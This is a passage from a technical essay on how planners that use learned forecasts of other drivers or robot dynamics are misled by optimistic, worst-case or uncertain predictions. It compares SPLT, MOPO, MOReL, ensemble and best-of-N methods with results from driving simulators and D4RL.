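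With y for the behaviour of the other drivers, the two rules are

- average over what may happen: min over a of E_y[ĉ(a, y)]
- keep the best sequence: min over a of min over y of ĉ(a, y)

The second rule treats y as something the car can choose. Sampling more futures makes this problem worse. If the van brakes in 30 per cent of futures, a planner that samples ten futures for the merge has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one where the van brakes.

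Villaflor, Huang and colleagues call this optimism bias in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They illustrate it with an example that has five states and two actions. From the starting state, the first action leads to a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, so it is worth 0 on average. The second leads to 6 or 4, also with equal probability, for an average of 5.

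Two existing methods both choose the worse action in this example. The Trajectory Transformer learns to continue sequences of states, actions and rewards, much as a language model continues text, and then searches for the continuation with the highest total reward, called the return. The highest return here is 10, so it picks the first action. The Decision Transformer does not search. It takes a target return and outputs the action that most often went with that return in the data. Its default target is the highest return in the data, also 10, which only the first action produced, so it picks that action too. A target of 6 would have led to the better action, but choosing that target requires knowing in advance how much of a return depends on luck.

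Neither method makes a prediction error here. The reward of 10 is a real possibility and the model gives it the right probability, so more data would not help. In the optimizer's curse, by contrast, the search favors plans with errors in their forecasts, and a more accurate predictor reduces the harm.

### The car that might brake

Villaflor and colleagues then tested the methods on a simple driving task in which the ego vehicle follows another car along a straight line for ten seconds. Half the time the car in front speeds up and drives on, and half the time it brakes hard at the last possible moment to stop just before the 70 m mark, then continues. Its earlier movement doesn't show which it will do. The ego vehicle earns reward for the distance it covers and loses 100 for a crash. It can slow by at most 1 m/s², so it needs 50 m to stop from its top speed of 10 m/s and can't safely stay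 close while waiting to see whether the other car brakes.

The training data came from controllers that ranged from timid to aggressive, including some that crashed. The team's own method, the SPLT Transformer, trains one network for the ego vehicle's behaviour and another for everything else. Each network has a few on-off variables that stand for different styles of driving or different intentions, with at most 16 combinations per network. The planner forecasts every pairing of an ego behaviour i with a future j, at most 256 in all, and picks the behaviour with the best worst case:

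max over i of min over j of R(i, j)

where R is the forecast return. It executes the first action and repeats the procedure. In the five-state example, this rule compares −10 with 4 and picks the second action.

| Method | Average return | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min search (SPLT) | 78.5 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target set to the best controller's average | 68.9 | 100% |
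| Trajectory Transformer, wider search | 67.3 | 91.7% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recorded driving | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target set to the highest return | 28.5 | 50% |
| Best controller in the data | 78.6 | 100% |

When the Decision Transformer was given the highest return as its target, it crashed every time the car in front braked. The Trajectory Transformer was safe by default because its search discards unlikely continuations, which kept it close to plain imitation. When the search discarded fewer continuations, the model earned more reward but sometimes crashed, because it picked sequences in which both cars kept going at full speed.

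### Results in a driving simulator

The advantage of max-min search was smaller in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. On the NoCrash benchmark, the car drives set routes through dense traffic in a town that was not in the training data. The Leaderboard routes add lane changes and motorway driving, and their score combines distance completed, collisions and traffic offences. The doctoral thesis *Offline Learning for Stochastic Multi-Agent Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Villaflor, 2024) reports the same comparison with different figures.

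| Method | NoCrash success, 2022 paper | NoCrash success, thesis | Leaderboard score, 2022 paper | Leaderboard score, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min search (SPLT) | 96.3% | 99.7% | 68.5 | 52.4 |
| Imitation | 95.3% | 97.7% | 51.7 | 46.4 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 89.0% | 87.0% | 55.7 | 42.3 |
| Decision Transformer, highest target | 92.0% | 93.0% | 63.4 | 41.8 |
| Decision Transformer, tuned target | 96.0% | 96.0% | 70.4 | 51.0 |
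| Implicit Q-learning | 99.0% | not given | 66.5 | not given |
| Driving program that supplied the data | 100% | 100% | 70.1 | 84.6 |

On NoCrash, both methods prone to optimism did worse than imitation, as Villaflor and colleagues had predicted. But implicit Q-learning, which learns a cautious estimate of each action's value and does not search through forecasts, had a higher success rate than max-min search and drove faster. On the Leaderboard routes in the 2022 paper, the tuned Decision Transformer scored slightly higher than max-min search, although the difference is well within the variation between training runs. Even with the highest target, the Decision Transformer had slightly fewer collisions per kilometre than max-min search on these routes (1.7 against 1.9), so optimism can't explain all the differences between methods.

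The target is hard to tune. The team found the best value to be arbitrary and needed trial runs in the simulator to find it. A carmaker would have to replace those runs with trial and error on the road.

Max-min search also protects only against futures the world network can generate. Villaflor traces many of the method's failures on the Leaderboard routes to vehicles approaching from the side or from behind in another lane. In one case, the car changed lanes in front of a faster vehicle and they collided. The network received limited information about vehicles in those positions, so it could hardly forecast such a collision, and even its worst forecast did not include one.

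### The frozen robot problem

A planner can also be too pessimistic. At the extreme, it does nothing, which is called the frozen robot problem. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to a 2010 paper by Trautman and Krause. One cause is forecasts in which nobody reacts to the planner's vehicle. Another is uncertainty. Villaflor notes that when a planner is very unsure about the vehicles around it, the only perfectly safe action is to do nothing.

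Villaflor's thesis measures how much of the problem comes from assuming that other vehicles don't react to the ego vehicle. It uses ten merging scenarios in CARLA, each with 20 random traffic patterns. The forecaster gives every vehicle eight possible behaviours, and the planner picks the ego behaviour with the best average reward over eight sampled futures. In the full version, the network forecasts one step for all vehicles and uses the result to forecast the next, so the others can respond to the ego vehicle. In the comparison version, the same network forecasts every vehicle's complete path once, regardless of the ego vehicle's plan.

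The car got stuck in 20.5 per cent of episodes without forecast reactions and in 2.2 per cent with them. The crash rate was 1.2 per cent in both versions, so the bolder driving did not measurably reduce safety here. The cars in the simulator all follow an adaptive controller, with gaps and speeds that vary from car to car. The training data came from the same simulator, so forecasts that the other cars would make room were probably right more often than they would be among human drivers.

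Mustafa and colleagues varied the other drivers in the nuPlan simulator from cooperative to uncooperative and ran each planner 20 times per scenario. All the planners used the same forecaster, a smaller version of SMART, and the same sampling search, MPPI. When the car joined a road from a slip road, the planner that forecast first and planned afterwards collided in 10 per cent of runs. Three planners that conditioned the forecast on the ego vehicle's plan collided in 15 to 25 per cent. The researchers attribute these collisions to forecasts that overestimated how willing the other driver was to yield.

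These percentages amount to two collisions for the first planner and between three and five for each of the others, so the comparison is only suggestive. It does show that a step-by-step forecaster such as SMART doesn't by itself prevent this kind of crash. Conditioning didn't reliably prevent freezing either. In left turns across oncoming traffic, the planner without conditioning deadlocked in 15 per cent of runs, and the three with it deadlocked in 10, 20 and 30 per cent.

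Planning for the worst case creates the same difficulty in another way. If the van would fail to brake in 1 per cent of futures, a planner that scores each plan by its worst sampled future has a 10 per cent chance of sampling that failure in 10 futures, 63 per cent in 100, and practically 100 per cent in 1,000. The planner therefore becomes more cautious as it samples more futures, even though the risk stays the same. SPLT avoids this by considering at most 16 futures.

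Too much caution can cause a crash. Zhao and Soatto (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, built a scenario in nuPlan in which a pedestrian steps out and walks slowly across the road. The car should speed up slightly and pass before the pedestrian reaches its lane. If it slows down, the pedestrian gets there first and the car may not have enough room to stop. A worst-case planner scored 49.0 out of 100 in this scenario, and a planner that averaged over the forecasts scored 100. When the pedestrian ran instead, the worst-case planner scored 91.9 and the averaging planner scored 59.2.

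### Mixing normal and adversarial forecasts

Zhao and Soatto's remedy is to keep the average but change the forecasts that go into it. Their concern is that forecasters underestimate rare behaviour such as running into the road. For each candidate plan, they draw some forecasts from the ordinary distribution p(y | s) and some from an adversarial distribution in which another road user comes close to the ego vehicle. The planner then averages the cost over the mixture

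(1 − w) × p(y | s) + w × p_adv(y | s, a)

The adversarial forecasts can be generated without recordings of dangerous behaviour. The forecaster is a diffusion model, which refines random noise into a trajectory over many steps. At each step, the program also nudges the trajectory towards the ego vehicle's plan, while the model's own refinements keep pulling it towards realistic movement. These forecasts therefore show other drivers moving towards the ego vehicle's planned path, whereas an overconfident conditional forecast shows them giving way to whatever plan the ego vehicle considers.

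The main setting uses eight adversarial forecasts and two normal ones per plan. The adversarial share, w, is therefore 0.8, which is not an estimate of how often pedestrians run into the road. On the scenarios with one pedestrian, the average score was 79.6 with only normal forecasts, 80.5 with w at 0.2, and 87.1 with w at 0.6 or 0.8. It fell to 62.1 with only adversarial forecasts. A 20% share of normal forecasts was thus enough to stop the planner from treating every pedestrian as a threat.

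Across all the scenarios, which also included a driver running a red light, the mixture scored 86.6. The next best planner, which used conditional value-at-risk (here, averaging over the worst half of the forecasts), scored 83.5. A planner with a firm limit on the forecast probability of a collision scored about 82. The mixture scored only 74.2 on the running pedestrian, well below the worst-case planner's 91.9. Every scenario contained someone behaving dangerously, so the scores don't measure how much the mixture would slow a car in ordinary traffic.

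### Updating trust in a predicted reaction

A planner can also start with a tentative forecast of how the van will react and revise it as the van moves. Human drivers do this when they edge towards the next lane and watch whether the car behind drops back. Mustafa and colleagues designed a planner that does the same. For each candidate plan, it samples several reactions and updates their probabilities along the plan. A plan that would quickly show whether a driver will yield tends to get a lower estimated risk, so the planner favours it.

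This planner had no collisions in 20 runs of the slip-road test. The result is encouraging but not strong, because a planner that collides in 10 per cent of runs on average would still have a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 without a collision. In the test of changing into an occupied lane, this planner completed 75 per cent of merges, compared with 37.5 per cent for the planner that forecast first and 56 to 63 per cent for the others.

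However, the drop in uncertainty that makes edging over attractive is itself a forecast. A network trained on recordings where assertive merges go together with yielding would forecast the same drop even if the van's driver had no intention of responding. The planner must therefore still compare the forecast with what the van does next.

BIBeR (Bayesian Iterative Best Response), the method that Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, introduced, makes this comparison explicit. It starts with forecasts that ignore the ego vehicle's plan, five possible paths for each road user, and with 128 candidate plans for the ego vehicle. Each path begins with a weight. The program then goes round all the vehicles ten times and multiplies the weight w of each path by

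exp(c × R)

where R is the path's reward for the vehicle in question, given the current weights of everyone else's paths. Paths that would lead to a collision lose weight. If the ego vehicle's weights favour merging, the van's weights therefore shift towards braking.

The number c is the confidence that this adjusted forecast is right about the van. It lies between 0 and 1, and the program updates it with Bayes' rule from the van's observed position:

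new c = L_adj × c / (L_adj × c + L_orig × (1 − c))

L_adj measures how well the most likely path in the adjusted forecast fits the observation, and L_orig does the same for the original forecast. Both assume a normal distribution around the forecast position.

Suppose c starts at 0.5, the adjusted forecast puts the braking van 1 m further back than the original forecast, and the assumed spread is 1 m. If the van is then observed exactly where the original forecast put it, L_adj is 0.61 times L_orig, and c falls to 0.38. Two more such observations reduce it to 0.18. If the van's reward is 2 higher for braking than for holding speed, each round multiplies the weight of braking relative to holding speed by 7.4 when c is 1, but by only 1.4 when c is 0.18. The forecast then stays close to the original, in which the van does not react, and the car drives more cautiously.

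A van that brakes gently, at 2 m/s², takes a full second to fall 1 m behind a van that doesn't brake. The observations that would lower c may therefore come late in a merge, and they provide no information about a driver the car has only just met.

Distelzweig and colleagues compared BIBeR with and without the confidence estimate in simulated traffic controlled by a learned model. The estimate improved the score for keeping a safe time to collision, especially in lane changes, but had no consistent effect on the other parts of the score. On 30 lane-change scenarios, the complete method scored 70.0 out of 100, while a planner that used the same candidate plans but assumed everyone keeps a constant speed scored 63.4. On randomly chosen, mostly routine scenarios, the constant-speed planner scored higher, 89.5 to 86.5.

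## Penalising plans the predictor is unsure about

BIBeR relies less on a forecast only after the van has begun to deviate from it. A planner can also account for doubtful forecasts in advance, by penalising each plan according to how uncertain the model is about its outcome. If the recordings contain hardly any merges of a certain kind, the car will then attempt one only if its predicted outcome is much better than that of stopping.

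### A policy trained on motorway recordings

Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, showed how much such a penalty can matter. They wanted to train a driving policy from recordings alone, with no trial and error on the road. They used 45 minutes of footage of Interstate 80 near San Francisco, where cameras on a 30-storey building filmed six lanes and a slip road as congestion built up. The footage yielded 5,596 car trajectories.

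The team first trained a world model. It takes the last 20 images of the traffic around a car, the car's position and speed, and an action, and predicts the next image, position and speed. They then froze the model's weights and trained a policy inside it. To do this, they ran the policy for a number of simulated steps, summed the predicted cost, and backpropagated the gradient through the model to the policy's weights. The cost had one term for coming too close to other cars and a smaller one for overlapping the lane markings.

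The resulting policy had a very low predicted cost of 0.05. In the test, it drove an average of 15 metres before hitting something or leaving the road, and it never reached the end of the filmed stretch. A car that neither steered nor changed speed reached the end 16 per cent of the time.

Henaff and colleagues then added a charge for uncertainty, which they measured with dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, called a mask, each time the network runs. It is normally used only in training, but leaving it on afterwards gives a slightly different model with every mask. These models tend to agree on inputs like the training data and to disagree elsewhere. The uncertainty of a forecast state is the variance across masks k, summed over all the numbers j in the forecast:

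U(ŝ) = Σ_j Var_k[f_k(s, a)_j]

and the policy minimises

Σ_t [C(ŝ_t) + λ × U(ŝ_t)]

where C is the predicted cost of a state and λ, set to 0.5, is the weight of the penalty. Because the sum runs over several steps, an action also pays for the uncertainty it leads to later.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Model uncertainty | 1,081 | 0.4 |
| Average distance | 14.9 m | 168.8 m |
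| Success | 0% | 73.5% |

The policy with the penalty looked worse in the model but drove far better in the test. Both policies used the same kind of model and the same driving objective apart from the penalty, so the comparison isolates the penalty's effect unusually well.

Two details of the penalty matter. The first is that it leaves out chance variation. The world model also has a random input, z, which stands for whatever the other drivers might do. The total variance of a forecast then splits into two parts:

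Var(ŝ) = Var_k(E_z[ŝ]) + E_k[Var_z(ŝ)]

The first part is model uncertainty, and the second is chance variation. The program estimates only the first part, by comparing predictions across masks with the same z. A penalty on the total would discourage the car from driving near anyone whose behaviour varies, even where the model has learned exactly how much it varies.

The program also applies a threshold to the uncertainty. It subtracts the average uncertainty found on the training data, divides by the standard deviation and sets negative results to zero. The policy is therefore not penalised for ordinary uncertainty, and it gains no advantage by seeking out unusually predictable traffic.

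In the test, all the other cars replayed their recorded paths whatever the controlled car did, so a car behind would run into it rather than brake. Henaff and colleagues think this made the task harder than real driving, and it may account for some of the remaining failures. It also means the experiment did not test forecasts of how other drivers would react.

### A bound on the true cost

A more general theory followed from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward that the policy earns in a learned model:

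r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward and u is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action.

The argument is easiest to follow for a single choice among plans, with costs in place of rewards. Assume that the penalty is at least as large as the prediction error for every plan, so that |ĉ(a) − c(a)| ≤ λu(a). Let the penalised cost be c̃(a) = ĉ(a) + λu(a), and let a* now be the plan with the lowest penalised cost. Then for every other plan a,

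c(a*) ≤ c̃(a*) ≤ c̃(a) ≤ c(a) + 2λu(a)

The first and last steps follow from the assumption, and the middle step follows from how the planner chose a*. With the penalty, the planner's regret is at most 2λu(a°), where a° is the truly best plan, whereas without it the regret could reach twice the largest error among all the plans compared. Large errors on other plans therefore no longer matter, and the planner loses little if the best plan is familiar.

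Yu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for policies that act over many steps, where an error at one step changes which states come next. They show that the difference between the predicted and the true return (the total reward) is a sum over the steps that the policy takes inside the model. Each term compares the value of the next state the model predicts with the value of the real next state. The program can therefore apply the penalty step by step, using only states that occur in the simulation. The weight λ has to be large enough to cover all the reward that could be lost after a bad forecast. In the version that Yu and colleagues prefer, with each step's reward counting 1 per cent less than the one before, λ is 99 times the largest reward available in a single step.

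The proof assumes that u bounds the real error for every state and action. In practice, MOPO trains several networks that each predict a mean and a spread, and sets u to the largest spread. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they leave λ for the user to set. The estimator is also questionable because predicted spreads mainly reflect chance variation. Taking the largest one makes the estimate more cautious, but it still mainly reflects chance variation.

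MOPO nonetheless worked well in many tests. In one, the recordings were of a simulated four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The average return was 14 without the penalty and 2,531 with it. The best recorded run would have earned 2,312 on the new task, so the penalty still allowed the policy to do slightly better than the behaviour in the recordings.

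On D4RL, a standard collection of recordings of simulated robots, the penalty raised the average score on 11 of 12 datasets. Random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert scores 100. The exception was a dataset for a one-legged hopping robot that included expert runs, where the score fell from 56 without the penalty to 24 with it. Imitating the recordings scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) likewise describes MOPO as often failing to recover the expert performance in its data.

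### Halting where the data run out

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaces the gradual penalty with a cut-off. It measures the largest distance between any two forecasts from four trained world models. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the simulation moves to an artificial state called HALT, which it can't leave and where every further step earns a large negative reward. The policy learns to avoid anything that leads to HALT, which exists only in the simulation and doesn't stop the real robot.

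The theory again limits how far the simulation can flatter a policy. Suppose the models' error is at most α wherever the program does not halt, and let R be the largest possible reward per step and γ the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. The return in the simulation can then exceed the real return by at most

2γRα / (1 − γ)²

plus a term for errors about the starting state. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.001, the first term is about 20R, while the highest possible return is 100R. Even an error this small at each step therefore leaves a wide margin on a long task. And the program can't observe α. It observes only how much its four models disagree.

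In the experiments, exploitation developed over time. Without the HALT state, the policies for three of four simulated robots improved at first, then often got worse after a few hundred updates. With it, real performance rose almost steadily, and the simulated return never exceeded the real one by much. On the 12 D4RL datasets, MOReL's average score was 64 and MOPO's was 37. MOPO did better on all four datasets from the half-cheetah robot, and MOReL did better on the other eight. The two methods also train their policies differently, so the gap does not prove that a cut-off is better than a gradual penalty. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in the gradual penalty because it lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states.

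No such method can make up for missing data. When Kidambi and colleagues replaced recordings of a partly trained hopper with the same amount of random movement, the learned policy's return fell from 3,642 to 2,354. They also proved that, in some problems, any method that relies only on recordings must lose reward when the best behaviour includes actions missing from the recordings.

### Planning with the most pessimistic model

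An ensemble can also protect a planner without a separate penalty term, if the planner scores each plan by the member that likes it least. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, call their version robust imitative planning. Its networks do not forecast costs or other drivers' movements. Each one estimates q_k(y | x), the likelihood that an expert driver would follow trajectory y in scene x. The planner searches by gradient for

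argmax over y of min over k of log q_k(y | x)

with an added term for reaching the destination.

In their illustration, three networks rate three trajectories in an unfamiliar scene:

| | Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 | Trajectory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Network 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Network 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lowest rating | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Network 1 alone would choose the first trajectory and network 2 the second, and both end in a crash. The third trajectory has the highest minimum and is safe.

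Filos and colleagues trained their networks on examples of the CARLA simulator's autopilot driving in one town. They then tested the planner on roundabouts, hills and turns at unusual angles, none of which occurred in training. The table gives the share of drives that reached the destination without a collision or traffic offence.

| How the planner combines the networks | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
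|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rating | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| One network only | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Average rating | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Lowest rating | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

On roundabouts, a planner that used the highest rating from several networks did worse than one with a single network. This is consistent with exploitation, because each additional network gives the search another set of errors to exploit. Using the lowest rating reverses the effect. Averaging the ratings did about as well as using the lowest, and with 40 to 70 drives per column, the differences are too small to rank the two methods.

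More than half of the roundabout drives still failed. Filos and colleagues write that using model uncertainty in this way is "not always sufficient" to recover in unfamiliar scenes, and they propose that the car ask a human to take over when the networks disagree strongly. Disagreement was a useful warning of a crash four seconds ahead, but the likelihood from a single network was not.

*Long-Tail Prediction Uncertainty Aware Trajectory Planning for Self-driving Vehicles* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2022) applied the worst-case rule to forecasts of other vehicles. The planner generated ten candidate trajectories and rejected any that would end in a collision under at least one forecaster's predictions. It was tested in the CARLA simulator on a left turn across traffic, where the other cars ignored the traffic lights. Some kinds of encounter were common in the training data and others were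 very rare.

| Number of forecasters | Safe plans | Average planned speed | Speed in the most common cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.09% | 6.89 m/s | 6.38 m/s |
| 2 | 99.23% | 6.66 m/s | 6.35 m/s |
| 5 | 99.61% | 5.91 m/s | 6.33 m/s |
| 10 | 99.65% | 5.63 m/s | 6.27 m/s |

With ten forecasters, the share of unsafe plans fell by about four fifths, mostly in the rare cases. The average planned speed fell by 18 per cent, but by only 2 per cent in the tenth of cases with the most training data, so the planner was cautious mainly where the forecasters had less data to learn from. The last five forecasters added almost nothing to safety but slowed the car by a further 5 per cent.

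### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Disagreement reveals only part of a predictor's error. For ensemble member k, the error on a plan can be written as

e_k(a) = b(a) + d_k(a)

where b is the error common to all members and d_k is what is left. The spread among the members depends only on the d_k. Training more members on the same recordings gives a better estimate of that spread and leaves b untouched.

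Several of the faults described earlier belong to b. For example, five networks trained separately on the recorded merges will all forecast a 97 per cent chance that the van makes room. Because their forecasts are almost identical, the penalty is close to zero and no value of λ will stop the merge. The wrong positions in the Wall recordings were probably a shared error too. Dropout has the same weakness, since all the masks apply to one network trained once. Henaff and colleagues note that methods of this kind can underestimate model uncertainty.

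The figures from Zhou and colleagues suggest that their forecasters also shared much of their error. With one forecaster, 1.91 per cent of plans were unsafe. If two forecasters failed independently, both would fail about 0.04 per cent of the time, but with two forecasters 0.77 per cent of plans were still unsafe. Some of those situations may have had no safe candidate plan. The accuracy of the forecasts also suggests shared error. If ten errors in a vehicle's final position were independent and scattered evenly around the true position, the smallest would be about 68 per cent below the average. The best of the ten forecasts was only 24 per cent closer to the true position than a single forecast, although averaging over several vehicles before picking the best forecast would also reduce this figure.

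A planner that minimises ĉ(a) + λu(a) still favours plans whose cost all the ensemble members underestimate by the same amount, because that error lowers ĉ(a) without raising u(a). Suppose an ensemble flags 99 per cent of the blind-spot plans in the earlier example, so that unflagged ones fall from 1 in 1,000 plans to 1 in 100,000. A search over 1,200 independent plans would then have a 1.2 per cent chance of including at least one unflagged blind-spot plan, compared with 70 per cent without the ensemble. A search over 9,000 plans would have an 8.6 per cent chance, so a larger search undoes part of the ensemble's benefit.

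Members of a small ensemble can also agree by chance. Suppose five members' forecasts for each unfamiliar plan are normally distributed. For about 7 in 1,000 such plans, the measured standard deviation will be less than a quarter of the true one. A search that compares thousands of plans can find those too. This is the optimizer's curse again, but with the error in the uncertainty estimate.

### How large the penalty should be

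The weight λ has to be large enough to deter exploitation but small enough to let the car drive. If the merge has a predicted cost of 2 and an uncertainty of 1.0, and stopping has a predicted cost of 6 and an uncertainty of 0.2, the car stops when λ is above 5. Stopping is right if the van would not have braked and the true cost of merging was 100. If the true cost was 3, the car has given up a good merge. The same λ has to serve both situations, and only a better uncertainty estimate could distinguish them.

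The mistakes also tend to make the planner too cautious. Recordings contain far more driving in lane than squeezing into small gaps, so a heavy penalty favours holding back and can produce another version of the frozen robot problem. But caution can have other causes. Henaff and colleagues found that their policies could slow down too much because the safe distance in their cost function grew with speed. A slower car therefore had a lower predicted cost, and the policy tried to speed up only when another car came close. They fixed this by blocking one path for the derivative, without having to change the penalty.

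*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows the same trade-off in a world model of a four-legged robot. Without a penalty, the policy earned a higher reward in the model and visited more uncertain states. A larger λ lowered the reward in the model but narrowed the gap between that reward and the one in a conventional simulator. Henaff and colleagues found this pattern seven years earlier, and choosing λ well still requires results from outside the model.

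### The edge-of-reach objection

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that much of the success of uncertainty penalties has a different explanation. The main experiment replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which left no prediction errors to exploit and made the uncertainty penalty zero everywhere. If exploitation had been the only difficulty, the policies should have done at least as well as before.

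Instead, most of them collapsed. The table gives scores on five of the nine datasets for MOBILE, a later method with an uncertainty penalty, and for the team's remedy, RAVL. With a perfect model, all methods that penalise uncertainty become the same procedure, so the second column also applies to MOPO.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
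|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to short simulations. Because errors build up along a forecast, these methods simulate only k steps at a time, starting from a recorded state. A second network, the value function Q, estimates the reward that would follow. Training updates it by the rule

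Q(s, a) ← r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

where s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action that the policy takes there. Each update relies on the value of s′. If the simulation can reach some state in exactly k steps and never in fewer, that state always appears as s′ and never as s. The program uses its value again and again without ever correcting it. If the value happens to be too high, the policy heads for that state, and the overestimate spreads to the states before it.

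A simple test supports this explanation. Researchers trained a policy to move a point around a plane with perfectly known dynamics, using simulations of 10 steps instead of the full 30. The policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary state at the edge of its reach. When the researchers supplied the correct values for such states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states in training, the policy learned the task.

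On the D4RL robots, the estimated values also grew far too large for the model's rewards to explain. For exploitation to be the cause, the model would have had to predict rewards of around 100 million per step, but its predicted rewards stayed below 10 and did not exceed the true ones. RAVL therefore leaves the world model unchanged and makes the value function pessimistic, by training several value networks and using the lowest of their estimates in each update.

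On this account, penalties such as MOPO's help partly by accident. Model uncertainty and the chance of meeting a state at the edge of reach both tend to be high far from the recorded states, so penalising uncertainty also keeps the policy away from edge-of-reach states. If a developer relied on this effect, improving the world model could make the policy worse.

The objection is convincing for the benchmark that provides much of the evidence for MOPO and similar methods, but it doesn't apply to every case. Henaff and colleagues' policy had no value function. It minimised the cost summed over the simulated steps, so uncorrected values cannot explain why it crashed after 15 metres. They cannot explain the result of the Wall experiment either, because CEM scored each plan by its forecast end state. Sims and colleagues do not deny that exploitation occurs. They describe model error as a separate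 problem, observe that models for the D4RL robots are highly accurate, and suggest combining RAVL with an uncertainty penalty where models are not. Forecasts of human drivers are much less accurate than models of a hopping robot, so driving is a likely candidate for this combination.

MOReL may be less exposed too. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that MOReL's designers claimed it did not need severely shortened simulations. It also treats MOPO's penalty, MOReL's early stop and similar devices as interchangeable parts that a single program can combine.

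Some newer methods use uncertainty to decide when to end a simulation. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) replaces the penalty with a Bayesian objective, which accounts for the range of models that fit the data. It also runs each simulation until the model's uncertainty passes a threshold, rather than for a fixed number of steps. The threshold is at most the highest uncertainty found on the training data. Fewer states should then appear only at the end of a simulation, but those that do are the ones the model is most uncertain about. The threshold relies on the same kind of uncertainty estimate as the penalty, so an error that all the models share would not trigger it.

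*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stays closer to MOReL. It ends a simulation when it reaches unfamiliar states and counts all later reward as zero, without an added penalty. Whether zero is pessimistic depends on the scoring rule. If the policy would otherwise keep earning positive rewards, reaching those states lowers its score. If the score can only fall, as in Henaff and colleagues' experiment, ending the simulation would prevent further losses, and the policy would have a reason to seek out the states that the model cannot predict.

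## Keeping plans close to recorded driving

An uncertainty penalty doesn't help when every model in an ensemble makes the same mistake. Other remedies limit the planner's search without estimating uncertainty. The planner either considers only plans similar to the recorded ones or penalizes plans that differ from them, because training has made the predictor's average error small on plans like those in the recordings.

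### How much a limited search can lose

For a given scene, let p(a) be the distribution of plans in the data and q(a) the distribution of the planner's choices. Suppose no plan is more than K times as likely under q as under p. The expected size of the error in the chosen plan is then

Σ q(a) × |e(a)| ≤ K × Σ p(a) × |e(a)|

because q(a) ≤ K × p(a) in every term. The sum on the right is the predictor's average error on recorded-style plans. The worst-case regret bound, by contrast, depends on the largest error among all the plans compared. Here a huge error on a rare plan does limited harm, since the planner can pick that plan at most K times as often as drivers did.

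The simplest way to enforce such a limit is to draw N plans from p and pick the one with the lowest predicted cost. The planner can only pick a plan it has drawn, and the chance of drawing plan a at least once in N tries is at most N × p(a), so K is at most N. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the exact ratio, N × F^(N−1), where F is the share of plans that score no better than a. With ten draws, the ratio is close to 10 for the best-scoring plans and 0.02 for a plan in the middle of the ranking.

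In the earlier example with blind spots, 1 plan in 1,000 has an error of 100. Those plans add 0.1 to the average error, so under the bound they can add at most 10 to the chosen plan's expected error when the planner draws 100 plans. They actually add about 9.5. Drawing plans from recorded driving therefore limits this error, but the limit rises with every extra draw.

The bound is much too loose for ordinary noise. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses a tighter one for such cases, proportional to √(N × mean squared error). If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the planner draws 100 plans, the first bound is 16 and the square root is 2, while the chosen plan's error averages 0.5.

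Huang and colleagues study language models that generate N answers and return the one a learned scoring model scores highest, but the mathematics is the same. Their bound on regret has one term that shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, and another that grows with √N. They prove that this growth is unavoidable in some problems. On school maths questions, picking the best of 8,192 answers gave an accuracy 5.6 per cent lower than taking a single answer when the scoring model was weak, and 13.1 per cent higher with the strongest scoring model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) proposes using logged data to choose the N that maximises a cautious estimate of the improvement over a single answer.

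CEM has no such cap. In the idealised refitting example, ten rounds moved the search mean 12 standard deviations from its start. Even if the starting distribution matched recorded driving exactly, the plan at the new mean would be about 10^31 times as likely under the search distribution as in the data.

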